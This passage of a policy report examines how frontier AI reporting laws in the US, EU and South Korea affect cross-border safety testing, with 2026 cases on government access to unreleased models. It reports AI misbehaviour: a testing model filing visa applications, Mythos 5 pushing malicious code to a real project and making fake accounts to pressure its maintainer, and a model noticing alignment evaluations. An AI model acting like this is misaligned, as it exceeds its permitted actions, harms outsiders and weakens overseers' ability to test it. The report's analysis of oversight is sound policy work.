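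Writing a $50,000 report adds 0.1% to the cost of a $50 million project. If a leak of its contents would cost the developer $500 million in lost business, a 1% chance of a leak is an expected loss of $5 million, a hundred times the cost of writing the report. Large developers therefore have more reason to ask for confidentiality than for shorter forms.

The university example is also rather unrealistic, because nobody can train a model with 10^26 operations for $200,000. A project below the threshold has no reporting costs and no compulsory disclosure, so R and q are zero and nothing offsets the benefit G. The university would have costs only if it worked on a developer's covered model and had to help with the report. Even then, most of the 333 hours would not count, because the developer must report on its model with or without a foreign partner. If the partner's tests add 20 hours of work,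 R is only $3,000.

Confidential filing and redaction reduce qL for the people who report, but they also reduce G for other researchers who would have read the results.

### Projects that the law does not cover

Over-compliance can stop a project that the law does not cover. Suppose a university's lawyers see a 20% chance that the law applies to such a joint project. They might count 20% of the $50,000 reporting cost, or $10,000, and add $5,000 for legal advice. A project with an expected gain of $12,000 now looks like a $3,000 loss, so the university drops it.

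This may be the main way the laws could hurt small international projects, because the real costs fall on so few developers. It is also the easiest problem to fix, since clearer guidance does not require anyone to hide test results.

### What the evidence should look like

Each of these explanations predicts a different pattern.

| If this matters | One would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Staff time | Small covered groups drop joint projects while large developers continue; more projects end under quarterly reporting than under yearly reporting |
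| Trade secrets | Joint testing falls more under public disclosure than under confidential filing |
| Named partners | Partners ask for anonymity or leave, especially those from rival countries |
| Government restrictions | Joint work on cyberattacks or biological weapons stops after an official order, while work on bias continues |
| Conflicting rules | Projects fall between countries with different requirements and recover once they recognise each other's reports |
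| Legal liability | Optional tests disappear while required ones continue; a safe harbour brings some back |
| Over-compliance | Groups outside the law withdraw, then return after clearer guidance |
| Competition law | Rival companies stop working together but keep their university and government partners |
| Useful published results | Foreign researchers reuse the results, run fewer duplicate tests and start new joint projects |

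Some of these patterns would be easy to confuse. A company that fears both lawsuits and its competitors might cancel a joint test for either reason. Evidence from after a safe harbour took effect would help distinguish the two, because a safe harbour would reduce the fear of lawsuits without hiding anything from competitors.

It is hard to tell from published reports alone which tests companies have stopped running or which results they have withheld. In Ding's model, a reward for voluntary warnings can make the rival speed up more often without changing the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories. Someone who looked only at the warnings could easily miss the acceleration. Ding recommends comparing the warnings with confidential records of all the tests, held by a regulator or an independent evaluator.

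## Which joint projects the laws cover

Few joint projects are large enough for the current reporting laws to cover them. The laws in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as would the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026. The European Union's threshold is 10^25. Hardly any university can afford to train a model of either size. A small group could still fall within the wording of a law by modifying a very large model or joining a consortium that trains one.

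### The laws compared

Illinois modelled its law on California's and New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses many of the same definitions. The EU AI Act sets general duties, and developers can sign a Code of Practice that spells out how to meet them.

| Law | Whom it covers | What developers must report about tests | Who receives it |
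|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; "large" developers also have annual revenue above $500 million | Large developers summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | The public; the state's emergency office receives incident reports and summaries about internal use |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | The public; an office in the state's financial regulator |
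| Illinois SB 315 (phased in during 2027 and 2028) | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly independent audit | The public; the state's emergency agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models presumed to pose "systemic risk" because they took more than 10^25 operations, or that the European Commission designates | Evaluations, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour; the Code adds a detailed report on each model | The Commission's AI Office; the public gets a summary only where the risks call for one |
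| South Korea AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Businesses with AI systems at 10^26 operations or more | The results of identifying, assessing and reducing risks | The science ministry |
| US FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; "large" ones also have over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Risk assessments and their results; large developers also need a yearly audit | The public; the Commerce Department; state attorneys general who ask to take part |

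The laws also differ in their deadlines, secrecy and exemptions.

| Law | Deadlines | Confidentiality | Research exemption | Names of owners or partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Test summary by release; incidents within 15 days | Developers may redact public reports; incident reports are exempt from public-records requests | None | None |
| New York | Test summary by release; incidents within 72 hours | Same as California | Academic research at colleges and universities in New York State | Owners of at least 5% of a large private developer, or 50% of a listed one |
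| Illinois | Test summary by release; incidents within 72 hours; audit report within 30 days of receipt | Developers may redact the public audit report | None in Latham & Watkins' summary | Ownership information; the people who did the audit |
| European Union | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; model report normally by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Officials must protect trade secrets | Models used solely for scientific research; research before a model reaches the market | Developers outside the EU appoint a representative there |
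| South Korea | Set by the ministry | The act does not require a public version | No general exemption for universities | Large foreign companies appoint a representative in Korea |
| FRONTIER Act | Test results by release; incidents within 72 hours | Developers may redact public reports but must send the Commerce Department the full text | None | Same as New York; also the people who did the audit |

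The three states' laws and the FRONTIER Act shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Under the state laws, a developer's duties depend on its revenue as well as its computation. A developer that passes 10^26 operations but takes in no more than $500 million a year must publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and not its test results. California and New York can fine only large developers for failing to publish or report.

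The FRONTIER Act is less clear about small developers. It would require every developer above 10^26 operations to publish its catastrophic-risk assessments "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue". But the bill requires only large developers to have a framework, a document explaining how they manage such risks. A small developer without one might have no test results to publish. But an official could read the clause as a duty to carry out assessments, and the bill would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, whatever the developer's size.

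No American law in the tables makes a developer name its foreign research partners. California and New York ask only about "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". But the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large private developer to list anyone who owns 5% of it or did so in the past five years. A foreign university with a 5% stake in a company its researchers founded would have to be listed, but not one that had only written papers with the company.

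The grounds for redaction cover the developer's own trade secrets and U.S. national security, but not a foreign partner's trade secrets or another country's national security. This probably matters little under the state laws, because a developer can leave sensitive details out of a summary. It would matter more under the FRONTIER Act, because the Commerce Department would receive the redacted material.

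New York's university exemption also favours local researchers. If Cornell University and a university in Zurich trained a model above the threshold together, only Cornell would be exempt for its academic research. The European exemption for scientific research does not depend on where the researchers are, but it is hard to claim once a team releases a model for anyone to use.

### The White House's demand in October 2026

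In October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The department processed none of them. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, according to an Axios report relayed in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force called this a national security obligation and said it applied to all AI companies. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the instruction as covering any "rogue behavior" by the companies' products.

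The task force named no penalties or means of enforcement. Aydogan's account also gives no compute threshold, deadline or legal basis, so it is unclear whether "all AI companies" includes a small start-up, a foreign company or a university spin-out. The demand seems to cover less serious events than the state laws. California's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury, catastrophic harm, or deception by a model that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so twenty unsuccessful visa applications would probably not qualify.

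The demand covers incidents and does not require companies to hand over test results. But the two can easily overlap, as in the Anthropic case, where the model that filled in the forms was a testing model. If an American model escaped from a foreign institute's test environment, in London for example, the developer might have to report it to the White House. An institute that wanted to keep its tests confidential would have reason to ask about this before agreeing to take part.

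### A university team in Toronto and Zurich

Suppose researchers in Toronto and Zurich take an open model (one whose weights anyone can download), fine-tune it for a particular purpose with 10^23 operations of further training, and publish the result. Whether they have any reporting duties depends mostly on the size of the model they started with.

If the original model took 5 × 10^24 operations, the total is 5.1 × 10^24, about a twentieth of the American and Korean thresholds, so the team has no duties under those laws.

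The case is harder if the original model itself took more than 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, a model's total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, so the team's version could count as a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who trained such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. The team used only a thousandth of that amount, so the most natural reading is that the team is not a frontier developer. New York's law uses the same wording.

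The FRONTIER Act leaves out California's words about how much computing power the person has used. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. This could mean only entities that did that much training themselves, or it could also include anyone who adds a little training to a very large model. Congress could easily fix this by copying California's wording.

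The state laws count a developer's total gross revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, and many large research universities take in more than $500 million a year. A university that counted as a frontier developer could therefore count as a large one, which would have to publish a framework and summarise its test results. Lawyers might also disagree about whether government grants are revenue. The laws are unlikely to be read this way, but the possibility might lead a cautious university to ask the team to choose a smaller model.

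Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a team that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 10^25 operations, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24, or 33 times what the Toronto and Zurich team used. That team would exceed the limit only if it started with a model trained with fewer than 3 × 10^23 operations. It would then have to document its model if it released it in the EU, but would still be far below the threshold for reporting safety tests.

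California may clarify its rule. By January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider comments from academics and open-source developers, and whether people can tell before they start training that the law will apply to them. Ziosi and co-authors list the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions the state still faces in implementing the law.

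### A British institute testing an unreleased American model

The state laws clearly cover a large American developer, but giving Britain's AISI access to a model three months before release does not itself oblige the developer to publish anything. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all exclude from "deploy" any sharing whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The duty to publish a report begins only when the developer deploys the model.

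When the model comes out, the developer's report could mention that a government institute tested it for several weeks, without naming AISI. AISI has no duties under the American laws, and Britain has no reporting law.

The words "primary purpose" may make some joint projects count as deployment. Suppose AISI spends two weeks testing the model and then lets other British agencies use it for two months to find flaws in hospital software. Evaluation may no longer be the main purpose, in which case the developer has deployed the model and must publish a report on a product it has not announced. In similar cases, the FRONTIER Act would let a developer that shares a model in confidence for security reasons postpone the public report, provided it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the time it shares the model.

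The developer's own promises could restrict the loan more than the reporting rules do. A large developer must publish a framework that includes its methods for preventing unauthorised transfers of unreleased weights, and it can be liable for up to $1 million in California if it breaks that framework. If the developer promises in its framework that weights will never leave its computers, sending a copy to London would be a violation, but letting AISI use the model over a secure connection would not. The developer can change its framework, but it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

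Theft or loss of control during the test is another problem. California counts stolen weights or loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops this condition, so if someone broke into AISI's computers and copied the weights, the developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. The bill excludes deception that testers deliberately provoke, but it has no such exception for loss of control. If a model escaped from a test environment in London, the developer might have to report it to the American government even if the test was designed to see whether the model could escape. AISI would presumably have to agree to tell the developer about incidents quickly and accept that the American government would find out.

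If the developer sells the model in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice, its report to the AI Office should include available reports from the outside evaluators it relied on. The Code allows for existing confidentiality agreements and lets evaluators control the publication of their findings. AISI could therefore keep its work from the AI Office by putting a confidentiality clause in its contract with the developer.

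So the reporting laws mostly don't affect this kind of collaboration, and a contract can handle the remaining difficulties. Export controls are a much more serious threat. For example, a confidentiality clause would not have got round the US directive of 12 June 2026, which, according to CSIS, blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

### An open-source consortium in five countries

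Suppose universities, volunteers and small companies in Canada, France, India, South Korea and the United States train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, publish the weights and earn almost nothing from them. Unlike the university team, they exceed every threshold in the table.

The laws differ on who counts as the developer. New York's counts a joint venture or any "group of persons acting in concert" as a person, so a whole consortium could be one developer even if it has never registered as an organisation. SB 53 applies to "a person" but doesn't define the word in its list of terms. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the developer is usually whoever coordinates the consortium, but it can be the consortium itself. Members would be wise to name a coordinator in writing before training starts, because otherwise each might assume that another is filing the reports.

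Mozilla's worry about volunteers could also apply to New York's law, because its wording on acting in concert is broad, but a volunteer probably wouldn't count as the developer under any of these rules.

If only the consortium's own revenue counts, it is a small developer in California and New York. It must publish basic facts about its model and report critical incidents, but it does not have to disclose test results and faces no fines for a late report. If the state adds up the members' revenue, however, five universities with $200 million each would have $1 billion, twice the threshold for a large developer. The laws count the revenue of affiliates, meaning organisations that control the developer or that it controls, and an equal partner in a consortium normally controls no other organisation in it. But if New York treats the group as a single person, it is unclear whose revenue would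 count as that person's.

The lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act has no minimum for revenue or spending. The consortium would have to publish a report and submit incident reports within 72 hours, and it could face the daily fines. Only the audits and registration fit the sponsors' description of the act as aimed at big companies. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin says that the act focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and ties coverage to substantial investment.

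Some of the incidents defined in the bill also make little sense for an open model. Unauthorised modification of the weights is a critical safety incident, but the consortium has given everyone permission to modify them. An army that fine-tuned the model despite a licence forbidding military use might count as making an unauthorised modification. The consortium could hardly be expected to know about every such case, and the 72-hour reporting period would start only once it had enough information to reasonably believe an incident had occurred.

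The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind anyone who knew about it and acted together with the developer, so it might reach the American member's partners in India or France. Enforcing it abroad would be difficult. A foreign member might still hesitate to join a project that another country's government could halt, but the government would have this power even without the reporting rules.

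The European rules are the heaviest for this consortium. The AI Act generally relaxes its documentation duties for open-source models, but not for those that pose systemic risk, and a model can meet the systemic-risk threshold regardless of its developer's revenue. If the consortium releases its model in France, it has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a group with little revenue could be fined up to €15 million. CSIS points out that the European rules cover more kinds of harm than the American ones, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, so the tests would have to be broader.

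South Korea's duty applies to AI businesses. It would probably cover a Korean company in the consortium, but a Korean university that gave the model away could argue that it was not running a business.

This is the project that a reporting law could most plausibly deter, since its members may not have lawyers in all five countries. But training with 2 × 10^26 operations is extremely expensive. A group that can get that much computing power from governments or donors can probably also pay someone to write its reports, and the donors may well insist on safety tests anyway.

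### Whether overlapping laws multiply the burden

California and New York require almost exactly the same contents in public reports, and both accept a system card, the long document that many developers already publish with a model. One document on one website can satisfy both laws, so the objection that every new law adds another full set of paperwork is weakest for these reports. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in those two states to need only "modest adjustments" for Illinois until the audits begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard. Both law firms earn money from complicated rules, so they have little reason to play down the work.

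Large developers have to send confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments to each of the three states, normally every quarter, which makes 12 filings a year, but they can reuse most of the writing. If the first version of each quarter's summary takes 80 hours and adapting it for another state takes five, the total is 360 hours a year, compared with 320 for one state alone and 960 if the company wrote every summary from scratch. These hours are illustrative, but the extra work should stay small as long as the states keep their requirements similar.

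Incident reports are harder to combine because the laws define incidents differently. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer may have to report the theft to the EU within days and perhaps to the White House, but not to California. Lawyers would have to work through each definition while engineers were still finding out what happened. Reporting to every government by the shortest deadline would be simpler, but some governments would receive reports they don't require.

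Under the state laws, one incident report can sometimes replace several. California's emergency office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter rules, and a developer can then follow those rules instead of the state's. New York allows the same but requires developers to send the state a copy of each report when they submit it to federal officials. In both states this applies only to incident reports. Latham & Watkins describes a similar provision in Illinois that might extend to audits and risk assessments.

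So far the states have little to designate. The federal review of models is voluntary, and a White House demand with no known deadline would be a poor substitute for a rule with a 72-hour deadline. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal duty and stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. If the clause worked as intended, the 12 yearly filings would become four. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then.

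These provisions would help companies that work in several American states. They do little for a project that spans countries, because neither California nor New York accepts a report filed in the EU or South Korea. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would treat a developer as complying with its requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security rules. That would spare a French and American consortium the Illinois duties, although the EU's are more demanding.

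## Cases from 2026: governments, unreleased models and unpublished findings

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them. This is the clearest recent case of a government interrupting cross-border safety work, and the request didn't depend on any reporting law. In December, the same two companies told the US government about weaknesses they had found in encryption, and an intelligence agency reportedly asked them to pause the research. Telling the government may have led to that request.

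### Britain loses access to a model

AISI has no legal power to demand models, so it depends on developers lending them. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions the public never saw, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic used their findings to improve its defences before release. According to PoliticsHome, Britain's government was the only one other than America's known to have direct access to Mythos in 2026.

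Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this was the first time anyone had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, the public release, but it lets approved researchers do cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. AISI could therefore still study the public version after launch, but it lost the chance to test the less restricted version while Anthropic could still change it.

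Politico reported the White House's request on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) states that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

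The security argument is reasonable. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, American officials would want to fix their own computers before anyone else learns what it can do. But that would justify a delay of only some weeks, and Britain is a close ally. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) mentions a more political motive. President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

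Only Mythos 5.1 is clearly known to have been withheld. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover these models too, and said it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The other accounts name only Mythos 5.1, so it is unclear whether AISI saw the later three before launch. According to a Cabinet Office spokesperson in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, OpenAI had let AISI test its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before releasing it at about the time Mythos 5.1 came out.

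### Whether the request caused it

Kommersant and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) both say that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 after the White House made its request. The dates don't quite fit, because Anthropic had launched the model without AISI more than three weeks before Politico's report. The White House may have asked privately in August. Anthropic said at launch that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, at home and abroad, which supports this, as does the official's remark about a standing policy.

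But Anthropic and AISI had another reason to be careful in September. In July, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and nobody was harmed. Ticong reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

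Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also paused its riskiest ones and resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer might well have hesitated to share a new hacking model with a laboratory whose last test had effects outside the test environment.

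This can't be the whole explanation. AISI was still able to test GPT-6 Astra before release, during its pause. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that these figures do not predict real-world behaviour, but they suggest that the model it withheld was the safer of the two. AISI also tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had limited it to selected American organisations after a government review.

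The July incident is also the only case here in which publishing a safety report could have damaged a partnership. AISI published an account of misbehavior by a model from the American company Anthropic, and within weeks it lost access to the company's next model. Disclosure can harm collaboration if developers punish testers for publishing bad news, but there is no evidence that Anthropic did so. The company acknowledged the episode, and in October it published its own analysis of why the model had misbehaved, separately from AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). A company that resented the publicity would probably not have published more about the incident. AISI had also published its account voluntarily.

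### A request that was hard to refuse

Most accounts say the White House "asked" the companies, while Butcher says it "ordered" them. If it was only a request, stopping the collaboration was formally the companies' choice, but events since June had given them good reason to comply.

That month the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government then asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the voluntary process promised in President Trump's June order did not exist yet.

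In August CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their most capable models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the White House called participation voluntary, though CNBC's sources disagreed. Officials were also planning a security review of models before release. It would cover only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

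By September, a company that refused a request could reasonably expect a directive. According to Kommersant, Politico reported that neither company objected. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

None of this, including the White House's September request, required a reporting law. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes how American officials test models under voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. California's law was in force, but it does not require developers to publish anything when they give testers access to a model.

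A rough comparison with the European Union counts slightly against the deterrence argument. The EU has the strictest reporting duties of any government with such a law, while Britain has none. If those duties deterred developers from working with foreign testers, the EU would probably lose access before Britain did. But ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in the same week that the Financial Times reported Britain's exclusion. The evidence is limited because ENISA got an older model after months of talks, the EU's safety reports go to a different office, and ENISA also had no access to Mythos 5.1.

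### British and American reactions

British officials privately feared that American developers were turning protectionist, but the government did not criticise Anthropic in public. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working closely with the company and that no country could deal with these risks alone.

The Next Web collected several quite different reactions from outside government. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. If that is right, leaving testing to the Americans means that fewer problems are found before release. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more exclusions. He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network that depends on early access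 to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing compulsory, because an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth". Such a law in Britain would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations and there was no British release to regulate. If Anthropic had wanted to sell the model in Britain while the American government forbade sharing it with AISI, the company could have obeyed both governments only by not selling it there.

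### Access returns

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. According to Butcher, the change restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, said that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered its questions, so the reasons for the reversal are known only from the British side.

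Two days before The Telegraph's report, the White House's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents. American developers therefore faced a new reporting demand and regained the freedom to work with British testers within one week. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that more reporting necessarily reduces collaboration.

The day after the report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a plan for developing good technical practice with industry. In it, AISI said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. This may have reassured Washington, though nothing suggests it was part of a deal.

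British pre-release testing resumed. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the system card published with the model includes a section on AISI's tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI described testing a pre-release version. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

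The interruption lasted 40 days, from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to the reported reversal. It shows that one government can stop this kind of collaboration with a request and restore it just as fast, but not how often that happens or how reporting laws affect the many projects that involve no unreleased model. A count of models shared with foreign testers before and after California's law took effect in January 2026 would dip in September, and someone who did not know about the White House's request might blame the law.

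### Weaknesses in encryption

The other case, which concerns findings, became public in early December 2026, when The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to a summary on Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had earlier told the government about weaknesses they had found.

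On 5 December, the companies said in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They announced no pause and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency said these were separate from the company's unpublished discoveries, which concern cryptography already in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The agency evidently knew enough about the unpublished findings to tell the two apart, so at least an outline of them had probably reached one allied government.

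The companies appear to have reported the weaknesses to the government voluntarily. No known reporting law required them to, because a flaw in someone else's encryption is neither a test result nor an incident involving their own models.

Even so, this case fits the deterrence argument better than the British one. The NSA could ask for a small closed team because it knew what the companies had found. A researcher who expects that response might hesitate to tell officials about the next discovery, or to invite a colleague from Paris to join a project that could later be restricted to such a team. If a law made such reports compulsory, the researcher could avoid the problem only by leaving out the foreign colleague or dropping the project.

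The harm in that story comes from the restriction that follows the report. Even without a restriction, the companies would probably have kept the details from most people, because publishing an attack on encryption that people still use would help criminals and spies. The restriction should therefore be compared with the secrecy the companies would have chosen themselves, which might already have excluded most researchers abroad.

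The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar distinction in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). Goldwasser favoured disclosing such findings carefully but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If another laboratory can find the same weakness, confining the work to a small American team mostly shuts out foreign cryptographers who could help repair it. This is an objection to the pause, and it gives companies no reason to hide their findings from the government.

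As of 5 December, no foreign researcher or institute was publicly known to have lost a place in a project because of the NSA's request. The companies had not agreed to a pause, so it was too early to say whether the request had harmed any collaboration.

### When institutes test models together

AI security institutes have run several tests together without this kind of trouble. Experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led the first joint exercise of the institutes' international network in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on its use of several languages, and on whether it invented facts when answering from a given text, the US Commerce Department announced at the time.

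*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a larger exercise that Singapore led in 2025. Teams from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and gave them to two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. An AI model graded the answers, and people who spoke each language also checked them so that the teams could see how far to trust the automatic grades. The participants shared their prompts and methods with one another and published the results. Another exercise that year tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

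Anyone can download Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so the institutes did not need developers to give them access, and no government could have blocked it. Reporting duties also had little bearing on the exercises. The 2023 US duty was still in force during the first exercise, but Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold of 10^26. California's law did not take effect until 2026. The exercises are therefore poor evidence that reporting duties are harmless, because these tests would have gone ahead under almost any reporting law.

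These cases suggest that access is the main obstacle to joint testing. Nine governments could work together on models that were free to download, while one government's request was enough to keep a closed model from that government's closest testing partner. But open models are usually some months behind the best closed ones, so institutes that can test only open models will tend to find dangerous abilities late.

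The institutes also kept making agreements in 2026, after the laws in California and South Korea had taken effect. In May the AI Security Institute and its Australian counterpart agreed to work together on good testing practice and share research findings. In June Britain issued a joint statement with Germany, where the EU's reporting duties apply, on collaborating to make sure that advanced AI is developed safely. These are promises, which governments can make without running any tests, but neither Britain nor Germany publicly treated the reporting rules as a reason not to collaborate.

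## What published test results have given researchers and the public

Researchers who cannot test a foreign company's model before release can still read the test results the company publishes. Groups in several countries have built on such results, and a few have reused the tests. But companies usually leave out details outsiders need to repeat a test. The clearest cases of reuse so far involve work that no law required anyone to publish.

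### What publication is meant to achieve

Before California passed SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that more transparency would make companies accountable, help competition and increase public trust. It recommended that companies publish information about their models and that independent evaluators check it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into public accountability and to gather information that future policy will need.

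Readers of published test results need different amounts of detail. A legislator may need only one sentence, such as a company's statement that it could not rule out its model helping novices make weapons. A customer comparing two models needs to know that both developers ran the same test in the same way. A researcher checking a developer's result needs the prompts, the scoring rules and access to the model. Outsiders cannot produce some results, such as how a model behaves before its developer adds safeguards, because companies rarely release that version.

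### How much companies publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The reviewers could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, nine of which had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. They found no safety disclosure for 813 models, which leaves 13 with some safety information but no model-specific result.

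The companies may have tested more models privately. The count also goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published safety tests. If the reviewers counted minor variants as separate models, that also lowered the percentage. Without a similar count for American companies, it is hard to say how unusual 3.6% is.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, has found serious risks in Chinese models but anonymised most of the results it published, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A hospital in Jakarta choosing between two Chinese models would learn that some Chinese models have problems, but often not which ones.

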